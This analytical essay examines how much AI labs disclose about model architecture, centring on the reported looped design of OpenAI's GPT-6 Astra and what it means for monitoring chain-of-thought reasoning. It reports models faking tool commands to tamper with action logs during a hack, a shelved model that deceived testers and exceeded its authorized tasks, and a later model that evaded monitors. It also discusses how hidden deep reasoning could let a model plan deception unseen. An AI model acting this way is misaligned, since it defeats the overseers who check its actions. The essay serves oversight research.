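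The sources' anonymity makes their claims harder to check, since readers do not know how many had seen the models themselves. It also reflects the long-standing difficulty AI employees have had in speaking openly. Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024) reported that thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, had complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The signatories accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets, but wanted freedom to speak about risks. The Axios article is a fair example of how much people can say about risks without giving away a design.

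| Date | Speaker | What a rival could learn | Step | Likely use to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Altman | OpenAI had recently made some discovery | Below 2 | Almost none |
| July 2025 | Wei and Brown | Reinforcement learning could work on long proofs | 3 | Considerable for followers, little for Google |
| November 2025 | Sutskever | He had ideas about learning from few examples | 3, without a result | Small |
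| Spring 2026 | Brockman | OpenAI had a new and very large base model | 3 | Some, for companies with many chips |
| Autumn 2026 | Pachocki | Pretraining had begun to improve quickly again | 3 | Moderate |
| November 2026 | Employees, to Axios | Unreleased models were much stronger and harder to control | 2 | Small |

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities try to measure openness with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 facts it discloses about how it builds, tests or distributes a model. In the third edition, published in December 2025, 13 companies scored 41 on average. The average in 2024 was 58, though the researchers had since changed some of the questions and companies.

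Only a few of the points concern architecture. One covers basic properties, such as a model's size and general design. Another requires a description detailed enough for an outsider to implement the architecture. That level of detail is beyond step 4 and close to step 6. A company could disclose nothing about its design and still score well by answering the questions about data, computing power, risks and users.

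| Company | Total score, December 2025 | Design of its leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Public |
| Anthropic | 46 | Secret |
| Google | 41 | General type disclosed |
| OpenAI | 35 | Secret |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Public |
| Meta | 31 | Largely public |
| Alibaba | 26 | Public for its open models, secret for Qwen3-Max |

The total scores are therefore a poor guide to which laboratories share their designs. DeepSeek, which publishes nearly everything about its architecture, scored 14 points lower than Anthropic, which publishes almost nothing about its own. DeepSeek lost points on subjects such as its data and its models' effects on users, which might matter to a regulator even if they don't interest competitors.

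Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, partly because it released Llama 4 without a full technical report. But anyone who downloads the model can read the number of layers and experts in the files that come with the weights.

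## The dispute over the design of OpenAI's Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported what may be part of the model's design. Its article, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, said that an innovative technique had improved Astra's performance but would also leave less of the thinking visible in Astra and models like it. The technique was recurrent depth, which researchers also call a looped transformer.

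According to flyingpenguin's commentary *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old*, the technical claims came from one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. This person said OpenAI had used recurrence both in training and in the finished model, but had limited it to keep the chain of thought readable. Writing shortly after the release, Raschka noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed the report, though he thought it highly likely that Astra used some form of looping.

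The report was at step 4 on the disclosure scale used earlier because it named the technique. It also compared Astra's design to a published one, so competitors knew which paper to read first.

### How looping works

A looped transformer sends each token through some or all of its layers more than once, with the same weights, while an ordinary transformer uses each layer once per token. The idea goes back at least to a 2018 paper on "Universal Transformers".

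Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, is a simple example. It has 22 layers. After a token passes through all of them, the model feeds the output back into layer 1 and runs the whole stack a second time with the same weights, so each token gets 44 layers of processing.

Nanbeige stores about half as many layer weights as an ordinary 44-layer model, but it needs about as much computation and as much memory for the attention keys and values of earlier text. Looping is therefore mainly a way to improve a model of a given size. In experiments that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its multi-step mathematics. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because further passes brought small gains and made training slower and less stable.

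In other designs the number of passes can vary. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues placed four shared layers between two initial and two final ones, and varied the number of passes through the shared layers during training. Whoever runs the finished model can choose how many passes to use. The model stores only eight layers, but a token gets 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of processing with 32 passes, and 260 with 64.

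A model that does more processing between tokens can work out more before it has to write anything down. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model with 100 layers needs ten passes and has to write at least nine tokens along the way, which gives overseers a chance to catch the plan. If looping doubled the model's depth to 200, it would need five passes and might write only four tokens. At a depth of 1,000, it could finish the plan before writing any tokens.

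An ordinary model with 200 layers would have the same advantage, so the depth matters for monitoring, not the loop itself. But depth is easier to increase in a looped model. Adding layers to an ordinary model requires training a bigger one, while a developer with a design like Geiping's may only have to change a setting.

Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model does in internal numbers instead of words. The most worrying form would carry an internal train of thought from token to token without limit. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that a looped transformer is less worrying because the extra processing happens within each token, and the model passes nothing more to later tokens than an ordinary transformer does. Long reasoning still has to go through text.

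### The 2025 paper on readable reasoning

Critics of OpenAI could point to a warning that its own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed in July 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued that AI systems which think in human language give overseers a rare opportunity, since they can watch the chain of thought for an intention to misbehave, though it acknowledged that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour. The paper's signatories were about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations. Among them were Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, both of whom would soon criticise OpenAI.

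According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the signatories asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and their limitations in system cards, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. They also cited the design by Geiping and colleagues as one that might not need to reason in words, and recommended that developers document any decision to adopt such an architecture. The lead author, Tomek Korbak, works at OpenAI. In his November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, he again listed a shift towards hidden reasoning among the main threats to monitoring.

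Others saw the same feature as an advantage. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), released the same month, suggests that a model may reason in more complex ways if it doesn't have to express its thoughts as tokens.

When the Astra report appeared, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if it was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. This went further than the 2025 signatories, who had asked developers to measure, report and justify a loss of monitorability but had not demanded a ban on looping. OpenAI did report in Astra's system card, published with the model on 3 September, that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but the public first heard of the architecture from a journalist.

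The recommendation to document such decisions also conflicts with keeping designs secret. A developer that publicly explains why it adopted a looped transformer tells its competitors that it uses one. Laboratories may most want to hide the same designs that most concern safety researchers.

### The alarm and Pachocki's reply

The report came out less than a week after Redwood Research and METR had published their investigations of the Hugging Face hack, as Gizmodo noted. The investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", a remark quoted by Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

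The models involved in the hack had tried to tamper with the record of their actions by faking the commands they sent to software tools. Greenblatt reasoned that a model able to think at length in private might use the same trick to build a consistent false story, with no sign of the deception in its written thoughts.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that several experts feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Kahn also wrote, incorrectly, that a looped transformer's only output in natural language is its final answer. A looped model can still write a chain of thought. This mistake shows how easily readers could get an exaggerated idea of what OpenAI had done.

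About four hours after the report, Pachocki replied on the social network X that he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture, and that he would write about them soon.

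Several people changed their minds because of this number. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the report very bad if true. He called the clarification great news, but still urged companies to go no further. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but thought the risk of a gradual move towards many loops was very serious.

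Outsiders still can't infer Astra's design from the number. GPT-3 had 96 layers, but OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4. If it was 120, as Astral Codex Ten supposes for the sake of argument, Astra could have up to 240 layers of processing. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* offers a guess of three or four loops. Raschka points out that OpenAI could also have reached that depth with ordinary layers. Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the post.

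Nor is a factor of two obviously small. Researchers have measured how long a task, in terms of human working time, a model can complete without writing anything down. In one set of experiments, 1.3 times as many layers doubled that length. If the pattern held, a model twice as deep could manage tasks about six times as long:

2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.

An outside test of Astra with its written reasoning switched off later measured a length about seven times GPT-4's and four times that of OpenAI's next best model. The match is rough and may be a coincidence. The 1.3 figure comes from experiments on open models with several confounding factors, a repeated layer probably adds less than a new one, and Astra is better than GPT-4 in many other ways. But the comparison shows that Pachocki's number can be accurate even if hidden reasoning has increased a lot.

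Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, was also sceptical of limits on depth. He had asked specialists in the theory of computation, who so far agreed that such a limit achieves little unless it is very low.

### Achiam's standard for disclosure

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the report's publication but would neither confirm nor deny its contents. He was concerned about news stories that disclose, or claim to disclose, technical advances in frontier models. He argued that publicizing a method for training or running such a model should be understood to "accelerate frontier capability diffusion", the spread of an ability from the developer that first had it to others. He therefore thought that a decision to disclose should follow "intense debates behind the scenes", and that the public interest in the specific disclosure must be extraordinary and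 outweigh the harm from spreading the capability.

Achiam feared that accurate details would help competitors build stronger models, while Pachocki feared that competitors would give up on readable reasoning because they mistakenly believed OpenAI already had. Silence helps prevent the first harm but does nothing to correct a mistaken belief, so Pachocki had to disclose something. The Soviet missile boasts described earlier similarly led the United States to react to a lead that did not exist.

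Pachocki's post may even be compatible with Achiam's standard, since it gave a limit on the model's depth, which is a property of the design, and no method for achieving it. But he answered within hours, so any internal debate was short. By answering the question about depth and not the one about looping, he also gave readers some reason to think that the report was broadly right. A company that had adopted Achiam's refusal to confirm or deny as a general policy would not have given that hint, but it would have left the rumour uncorrected.

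There is a good argument for a high bar for disclosure, because disclosing a technique to calm a week of criticism may help a laboratory's competitors for years. Achiam's rule also covers every disclosure, including those that would make OpenAI look good, so it would be harder to relax for the sake of publicity than a case-by-case judgement.

The rule has two weaknesses, however. First, most of the people debating behind the scenes would work for a company that profits from secrecy, and outsiders who might have an extraordinary interest in a disclosure would not know there was anything to discuss. Second, the rule as Achiam stated it applies to technical methods in general, although a competitor gains far more from a working recipe than from the name of an old idea. A disclosure that does little harm should not need an extraordinary benefit.

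How the rule applies to Astra depends on another claim Achiam made the same day. He thought reading chains of thought had always been too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety, and that companies should not treat readable reasoning as a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation disagreed. He argued that the method's eventual failure is no reason to break it before a replacement is ready, and that there is a whole literature, much of it from OpenAI, on how far one can rely on it.

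If Achiam is right about this, outsiders lose little by not knowing that a design weakens the chain of thought. But if Shavit is right, the public has a strong interest in learning that a leading company may be weakening one of its main safeguards, and the leak might pass Achiam's own test. OpenAI's conduct fits Shavit's view better, since Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work.

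### Three questions from Greenblatt

Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's number but pointed out that it would also be true of a model with an adjustable dial, currently set low. He asked for three more pieces of information:

1. Could OpenAI readily run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and would it perform better?
2. Is Astra's ability to reason without writing, or to get past a monitor that reads its chain of thought, a large jump or above the earlier trend?
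3. Does the new architecture make it much more natural to increase depth in future models?

OpenAI could answer the second question with test results, which show what a model can do but little about how it works. The other two are harder to answer safely, and Achiam's worry about diffusion is a serious one here. If OpenAI said that Astra improved greatly at eight or sixteen loops, safety researchers would learn that adding loops was dangerous, but competitors would also learn that it was worth trying. A negative answer would reassure the researchers, but it would also save competitors some failed experiments.

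Geiping's model could use 64 passes although it had rarely been trained with so many, but in later work on another looped model, performance became unpredictable beyond the number of passes used in training. Performance on a common-sense benchmark levelled off after about eight passes in Geiping's tests, while mathematics and programming scores continued to improve. None of these models is close to Astra's size, so only OpenAI can say how the number of passes affects Astra's performance.

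### A shared standard or an audit

Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but warned that other companies might go further. He urged Pachocki to set up an industry-wide standard for monitorability, which he thought would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Some OpenAI employees agreed. Korbak wanted frontier laboratories to commit together never to train a large unmonitorable model, and his colleague Micah Carroll called for shared limits.

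A standard of this kind could limit how much a model computes between readable tokens without requiring companies to publish their architectures. Redwood Research has proposed tracking this quantity, called opaque serial depth. The standard would also address the incentive to copy deeper designs. If deeper models are better, a company that limits depth loses customers unless its competitors have to do the same.

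Public progress towards a standard was slow. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards", according to Axios. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it would not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has reached it.

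Dean Ball, a policy specialist who had joined OpenAI, saw the episode as a case for audits. He believed the claim that OpenAI was using neuralese was false, and compared the dispute to settling a listed company's finances through angry posts instead of audited accounts. He wanted independent experts who cared about safety to examine laboratories' architectural decisions and report their candid views to the government and the public, which he thought would require legislation.

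Ball's proposal answers much of Achiam's objection, because an auditor can see a design without publishing it. An auditor could also have answered Greenblatt's first question by running Astra at a greater depth. Every additional person who knows a design might still leak it. Critics doubted OpenAI's commitment because the company had worked against earlier proposals for regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that audits were badly needed but pointed out that until they exist, the alternative is public argument, some of it badly informed.

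Europe already has a limited version of such reporting. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market. TNW says the report covers tests, safeguards and the findings of outside evaluators, with five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples let outsiders check the company's work, but they would show little of any reasoning a model does in its internal numbers.

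### What competitors learned

Looped transformers were no secret in September 2026. Competitors could already read about several, including ByteDance's Ouro and a larger model called Loopie.

| Design | Published | Passes through the shared layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 2025 | 32 on average in training | 3.5 billion |
| Ouro | 2025 | 4 | 2.6 billion, in the version with 48 layers |
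| Nanbeige4.2 | July 2026 | 2 | 3 billion |
| Loopie | July 2026 | 2 | 20 billion, of which 2 billion are active |
| SMELT | September 2026 | 2, through the middle half of the layers | up to 54 billion, without the embeddings |

All of these are much smaller than GPT-4, which reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Competitors lacked evidence that looping is worthwhile in frontier models, and the leak gave them some. This is the situation described earlier, in which a laboratory's secret is that a published but neglected proposal works at large scale.

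Small experiments could have misled teams that tried looping. Raschka describes tests of another looped design, Mixture-of-Recursions, in which an ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, but the looped version caught up and often won at larger sizes. News that OpenAI uses looping in its best model would give a team that had tried only a small version a reason to try again.

The more a competitor trusts the report, the more the report should change its mind. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 40% chance that looping pays off in a very large model. If looping does pay off, the competitor expects to see a report like this half the time. If it doesn't, such a report might still appear one time in ten, because a source was mistaken or OpenAI made a bad choice. Out of 100 such cases, the report appears in 20 where looping works and six where it doesn't, so seeing the report raises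 the chance from 40% to 20 out of 26, or about 77%. These inputs are invented, but they show how a single anonymous source can make a doubtful experiment look promising.

Pachocki's reply narrowed the search further. A team that had started from Geiping's paper might have planned to test dozens of passes. It would now know that OpenAI had built a leading model with at most twice GPT-4's depth, which points to a few passes at most. Published models were already moving toward fewer passes, so the reply probably saved competitors only a few experiments.

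The value of the secret also depends on how much looping improves a model. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The SMELT paper made a stricter comparison, keeping the computation per token, the number of parameters and the memory for attention about equal, and estimated a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training computation.

With a halving time of eight months, the lead-time formula used earlier gives a lead of eight to 27 months for Kahn's figures, but only about one to two months for those from SMELT. The stricter comparison is the better guide for a frontier laboratory, which would otherwise spend the same computing power on an ordinary model. OpenAI may have a better version than the published ones, and the gain may grow with scale. However, in a short note on the report, Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak"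 and thinks better data and training explain most of Astra's success.

The leak therefore probably shortened OpenAI's lead by weeks, or a month or two, over competitors that had not already considered looping. The strongest competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already discussed the technique, according to The Information's report as relayed by TechCrunch and then by Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*. A competitor could test the idea without training a new model from scratch, since researchers had shown in 2025 how to add recurrence to a trained one. Nanbeige's developers, however, got better results by training from scratch.

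The SMELT paper appeared in the same month as the leak, but it is unlikely to be a response, because experiments on that scale take time to run. If a competitor released a looped model in the following months, the release date alone would not show whether the leak had hastened it, since interest in the technique was growing before anyone outside OpenAI heard about Astra.

### Earlier rumours about Claude Mythos

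Outsiders had made a similar guess about Anthropic's Claude Mythos five months earlier. In April 2026, an open-source project called OpenMythos published code for what it thought was the model's design. According to Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026), the project's central claim was that Mythos may be a recurrent-depth transformer, which gets better answers by running its layers more times instead of having more parameters.

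The project based its design on published research and offered it as a hypothesis that others could test. It was much weaker evidence than the Astra report, which came from someone with knowledge of the model. In September a reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* asked whether anyone had refuted the speculation. The reader wondered whether a jump in Mythos's score on GraphWalks, a test of tracing links through a network, might be another clue. The jump is weak evidence about the design because a score can rise for many reasons.

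Still, the episode shows that people can discuss a technique even when a laboratory stays silent about it. OpenMythos gave developers who took it seriously a reason to try looping, and code to start from, without any leak from Anthropic. Anthropic also escaped most of the criticism that OpenAI received. As Astral Codex Ten points out, Anthropic could have built an equally deep model from ordinary layers, and nobody outside the company would have known to complain.

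### What OpenAI explained afterwards

Kahn reported that Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details of Astra's architecture. In the post, Pachocki promised only to explain why monitoring was getting harder. He did so on 6 September in *An Alien Mind*, where he gave three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much more capable even without written reasoning.

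The essay does not mention looping, give Astra's number of layers, or answer Greenblatt's first and third questions. Pachocki did call for mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, which is close to what Kokotajlo and Ball had asked for. He later disclosed OpenAI's pretraining scores, which likewise showed outsiders the company's progress but not its designs.

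His explanation may be correct, but outsiders cannot check it. More capable models need fewer written steps for the same problem, as Raschka observes when comparing the larger and smaller versions of GPT-5.6, so some decline would be likely even without looping. Measuring how much looping adds would require comparing similar models with and without it. OpenAI may have made that comparison when it chose the design, and could publish the effect on monitorability without revealing the layer counts.

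The problem continued in Astra's successors. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The company's head of safety systems described the model's behaviour without blaming its architecture. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than the first Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

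## Disclosing what a design means for safety without disclosing the design

Critics of Astra mainly wanted to know how much reasoning the model could do before it had to produce any text. A laboratory could answer them without publishing its design. It could release a single measurement of that amount, let outsiders inspect its work and publish their conclusions, or give the details to a regulator in confidence.

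### Opaque serial depth

The measurement is opaque serial depth, the largest number of computing steps a model can take in sequence without producing anything readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, defines it exactly. Counting layers would be simpler, but researchers don't agree on what counts as a layer, and some layers involve more sequential steps than others.

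The model's computation can be broken into small operations that each take at most two numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time and count as one step. For example, a computer can add eight numbers in three steps by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. An artificial neuron with four inputs needs four steps: one to multiply the inputs by its weights, two to add the results and one for a final adjustment.

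The model's opaque serial depth is the number of steps on the longest route from one readable item to the next. In an ordinary transformer, each written token ends the route. A transformer that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning therefore has about the same depth as one that writes ten, although it takes far more steps in total.

Different arrangements of operations can give the same answers, and finding the shallowest is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the minimum depth. Their hand calculations gave limits of 4,490 steps for the smallest of four Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. Such calculations can take hours, but their free calculator takes seconds and needs only the model's code, so a company can use it before training begins.

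The calculator's results are about 28% higher than the hand calculations, so comparisons need a single method. The calculator gives 14,856 for the largest Gemma 3 model. A company that compared this figure with a hand calculation for its own model would make that model look about a fifth shallower than it is.

A company could run the calculator on its secret code in front of an evaluator and release only the answer. But the calculator covers only some operations, and someone has to write a formula for each new operation. If a design uses new operations, the evaluator might have to either trust the company's engineers or see part of the design.

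### What counts as readable

The result also depends on which intermediate steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can use a given step to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or whether the developer trained the model to imitate human writing at that step, but they leave the decision to experts.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, propose a stricter rule. An output counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

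- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or computer code.
- The developer has not added raw numbers or invented symbols to the possible outputs.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it uses the words as a code for some other kind of data.

Under this rule, ordinary later training does not change a model's depth, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this weakness so that a company could calculate the depth before training a model, while it can still choose another design. They therefore also want companies to test directly how well people can monitor a model.

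Redwood Research worked through many designs in an earlier version of the paper. The table gives some of its results.

| Design | Depth compared with one pass through the model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with a written chain of thought | About the same |
| Agents that leave each other written notes | About the same |
| Looped transformer that repeats all its layers k times | k times |
| Model that reasons for 1,000 steps in internal numbers | 1,000 times |
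| Model that stores memories as internal numbers | Depends on the longest chain of memories |

For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. GPT-3 had 96 layers, used 12,288 numbers per token and could read 2,048 tokens, which gives 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064 steps. Because d and S affect the result only through their logarithms, a developer can make a model much wider without making it much deeper.

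Sheffield and colleagues found no open model deeper than 17,000 steps among those that write out their chain of thought, and they would be surprised if any closed model of this kind were more than twice as deep. Even fairly small models could be far deeper if they reasoned in internal numbers instead of text.

The measure still needs expert interpretation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it does a long sequence of very small calculations, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a flaw in their definition. They find Kimi K3's extra depth somewhat concerning because it comes from a different way of passing information along the text.

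### How low a limit would have to be

A company or regulator could use the measure to set a limit. Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* offers an early threshold. It counts a model as thinking mainly in text only if the model never takes more than 100,000 sequential operations without passing through readable words. Roger wrote the definition to settle bets about future AI and was not proposing a safety standard.

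Roger counts only heavy operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. A transformer layer has two in its attention part and two in the small network that follows. GPT-3's 96 layers therefore take 384 operations, or about 400, and

100,000 / 400 = 250 passes.

GPT-3 could have run through all its layers 250 times before each token and still met this condition. By Redwood's finer count, that is about two million steps (250 × 8,064), nearly 120 times the depth of the deepest open model. Roger also compares the threshold with the brain. If a neuron takes a millisecond to respond, 100,000 sequential steps take a person 100 seconds, which is plenty of time to think of a lie.

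Geoffrey Irving objected to this kind of generous limit. In a comment quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he imagined OpenAI claiming that a looped model still reasons in English because it occasionally writes a token. He argued that if the depth between tokens is in the hundreds, the limit is "a fake bound". He probably meant hundreds of layers, since existing models already take more than a hundred operations per token. He compared the claim to a company saying it monitors the chain of thought without ever giving its error rate.

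Theoretical work supports him. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can solve graph connectivity if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path links two points in a network, a basic part of multi-step reasoning. Under standard assumptions in the theory of computation, transformers of fixed depth can't solve it for inputs of every length.

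If a model needs a depth of c × log₂ n to handle a network of n points, doubling its depth squares the size of the network it can handle, because 2c × log₂ n = c × log₂(n²). A model that can handle at most a thousand points could then handle a million. A small increase in depth could therefore matter a lot, though this is only a theoretical possibility, because trained models often fall short of what their design allows.

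Estimates from safety tests are less alarming. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough calculation that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden sabotage. It also includes a guess that a model with twice GPT-4's depth could not devise a robust plan to fake its tool commands, but that one with ten or twenty times the depth might. These estimates are too uncertain to settle the right limit, but they suggest that a company should choose its limit by testing what models can hide at different depths, and publish its monitors' error rates alongside the limit.

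### What one figure hides and reveals

A depth figure may apply only to a model's current settings, as Greenblatt pointed out about Astra. Suppose Harrow builds a looped model with 60 layers and runs each token through them twice. If each layer takes 90 steps by Redwood's formula, the depth is 60 × 2 × 90 = 10,800. Harrow publishes this figure, then finds that the model does better with 16 passes and switches to that setting. The depth is now 86,400, although Harrow has not trained a new model.

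Sheffield and colleagues think companies should track the greatest depth they use in practice, but say the greatest depth at which a model could easily perform well would also be informative. Harrow could publish both figures and promise to announce any increase. But competitors would learn from the second figure that extra passes are worth trying. Harrow could instead give that figure only to an evaluator, who would publish whether it exceeded an agreed limit.

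Counting the passes for each token can also understate depth. In one memory-saving version of Geiping's design, the early passes for a new token can use results from later passes for the previous token. Information can then travel from token to token without going through the text, and the longest route grows as the text gets longer. The formal definition includes this depth because it measures the longest route through the whole answer. A statement about "depth" is ambiguous unless it says whether it applies to one token or the whole answer.

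A competitor could also learn something about the design from the published depth. Redwood's formula gives about 85 to 95 steps per layer for plausible widths and text lengths, so a competitor that saw Harrow's depth of 10,800 steps could infer that each token gets between 114 and 127 layers of processing. It could not tell whether Harrow had used 120 layers once, 60 twice or 30 four times, and it would learn nothing about the data or training settings.

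Harrow can make a competitor's estimate less precise by rounding the figure it reports. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, mainly so that both depths are calculated the same way. Harrow's model is about 1.3 times as deep as GPT-3. If Harrow rounded this to the nearest half, it would report 1.5, and a competitor could narrow the number of layers only to between about 106 and 166. Pachocki's comparison for Astra was less useful because it used GPT-4, whose depth is secret.

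A series of reports would reveal more than a single one. If Harrow's depth stayed near 11,000 for two years and then jumped to 60,000, competitors would know that Harrow had changed its architecture and considered the result good enough to use. On the earlier scale of disclosure, that is step 3, a hint at the kind of advance. Safety researchers would most want to know about that same jump, so rounding the figures can't remove this conflict.

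### Redwood's proposal for regular reports

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after the release of Astra, sets out how companies might report such changes. It would cover every general-purpose model inside a company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes the company never intends to sell, because developers can abandon a bad design more easily before they have built products on it.

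Companies would regularly publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across these models, including the greatest depth in significant use. They would explain their method and apply it to open models too. They would also say whether their agents exchange information or keep shared memories in a form people can't read, because these exchanges may add little to the depth figure.

Outsiders would verify the reports without necessarily seeing any architecture. Redwood thinks interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements could be enough. This protects the design well, but it works only if the people who know the design feel free to speak. If only three engineers know how many loops a model uses, the company could easily guess who contradicted its report.

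Redwood also proposes a measure that doesn't require anyone to know the design. A company would test how well its models perform without written reasoning and compare this with their general ability. Suppose the two scores have usually risen together, point for point, and a new design adds six points to the score without written reasoning but only two to general ability. That design has improved hidden reasoning more than the trend would predict. The models would first need training on similar tasks, because otherwise the test might understate what they can do.

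Companies would also share their evidence on how well people can monitor each model. Independent experts would check the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design is much deeper.

Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that a particular architecture is safe, and how it weighs performance against readable reasoning. Redwood also wants to know how much companies invest in such architectures, for instance as a share of their research computing and staff.

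The investment figure could help competitors more than the depth figure. If Harrow disclosed that it used 30% of its research computing on models that reason in internal numbers, competitors would conclude, perhaps a year before Harrow had a product, that it expected the approach to work. Moonshot's change of priorities after o1 suggests that such a signal can influence what competitors work on. Redwood acknowledges that its proposal would give away some intellectual property but considers the public interest strong enough to justify it. A company could limit how much the disclosure helps competitors by giving evaluators the percentage immediately and publishing it later.

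No company has to follow the proposal. A careful company that adopted it alone would be giving hints to competitors while they disclosed nothing. It could still adopt parts of the proposal, such as reporting a rounded depth figure, with little disadvantage.

### METR inside Anthropic

An outsider with access to a company's systems can study the design in context and publish only a conclusion. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give METR staff "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it might help malicious people and some, such as information about training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. METR would see much of that information and share its evidence and conclusions about the risks.

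Six METR employees received office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

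News reports differ on whether METR can see the architecture. NDTV's report says it is off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, also based on Reuters, mentions only that Anthropic may redact certain architecture details from METR's reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture by default, because evaluators who also work for other companies might leak it, but generally shares it after internal approval when an assessment calls for it. This could explain why the other reports differ.

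If Boero is right, METR can learn about the design when it has a specific reason to ask. But its evaluators may not know to ask unless they notice a sign that Anthropic has made the model deeper, such as shorter written reasoning. Anthropic could solve this by telling METR the opaque serial depth of every new model and sharing the architecture if the figure rose sharply.

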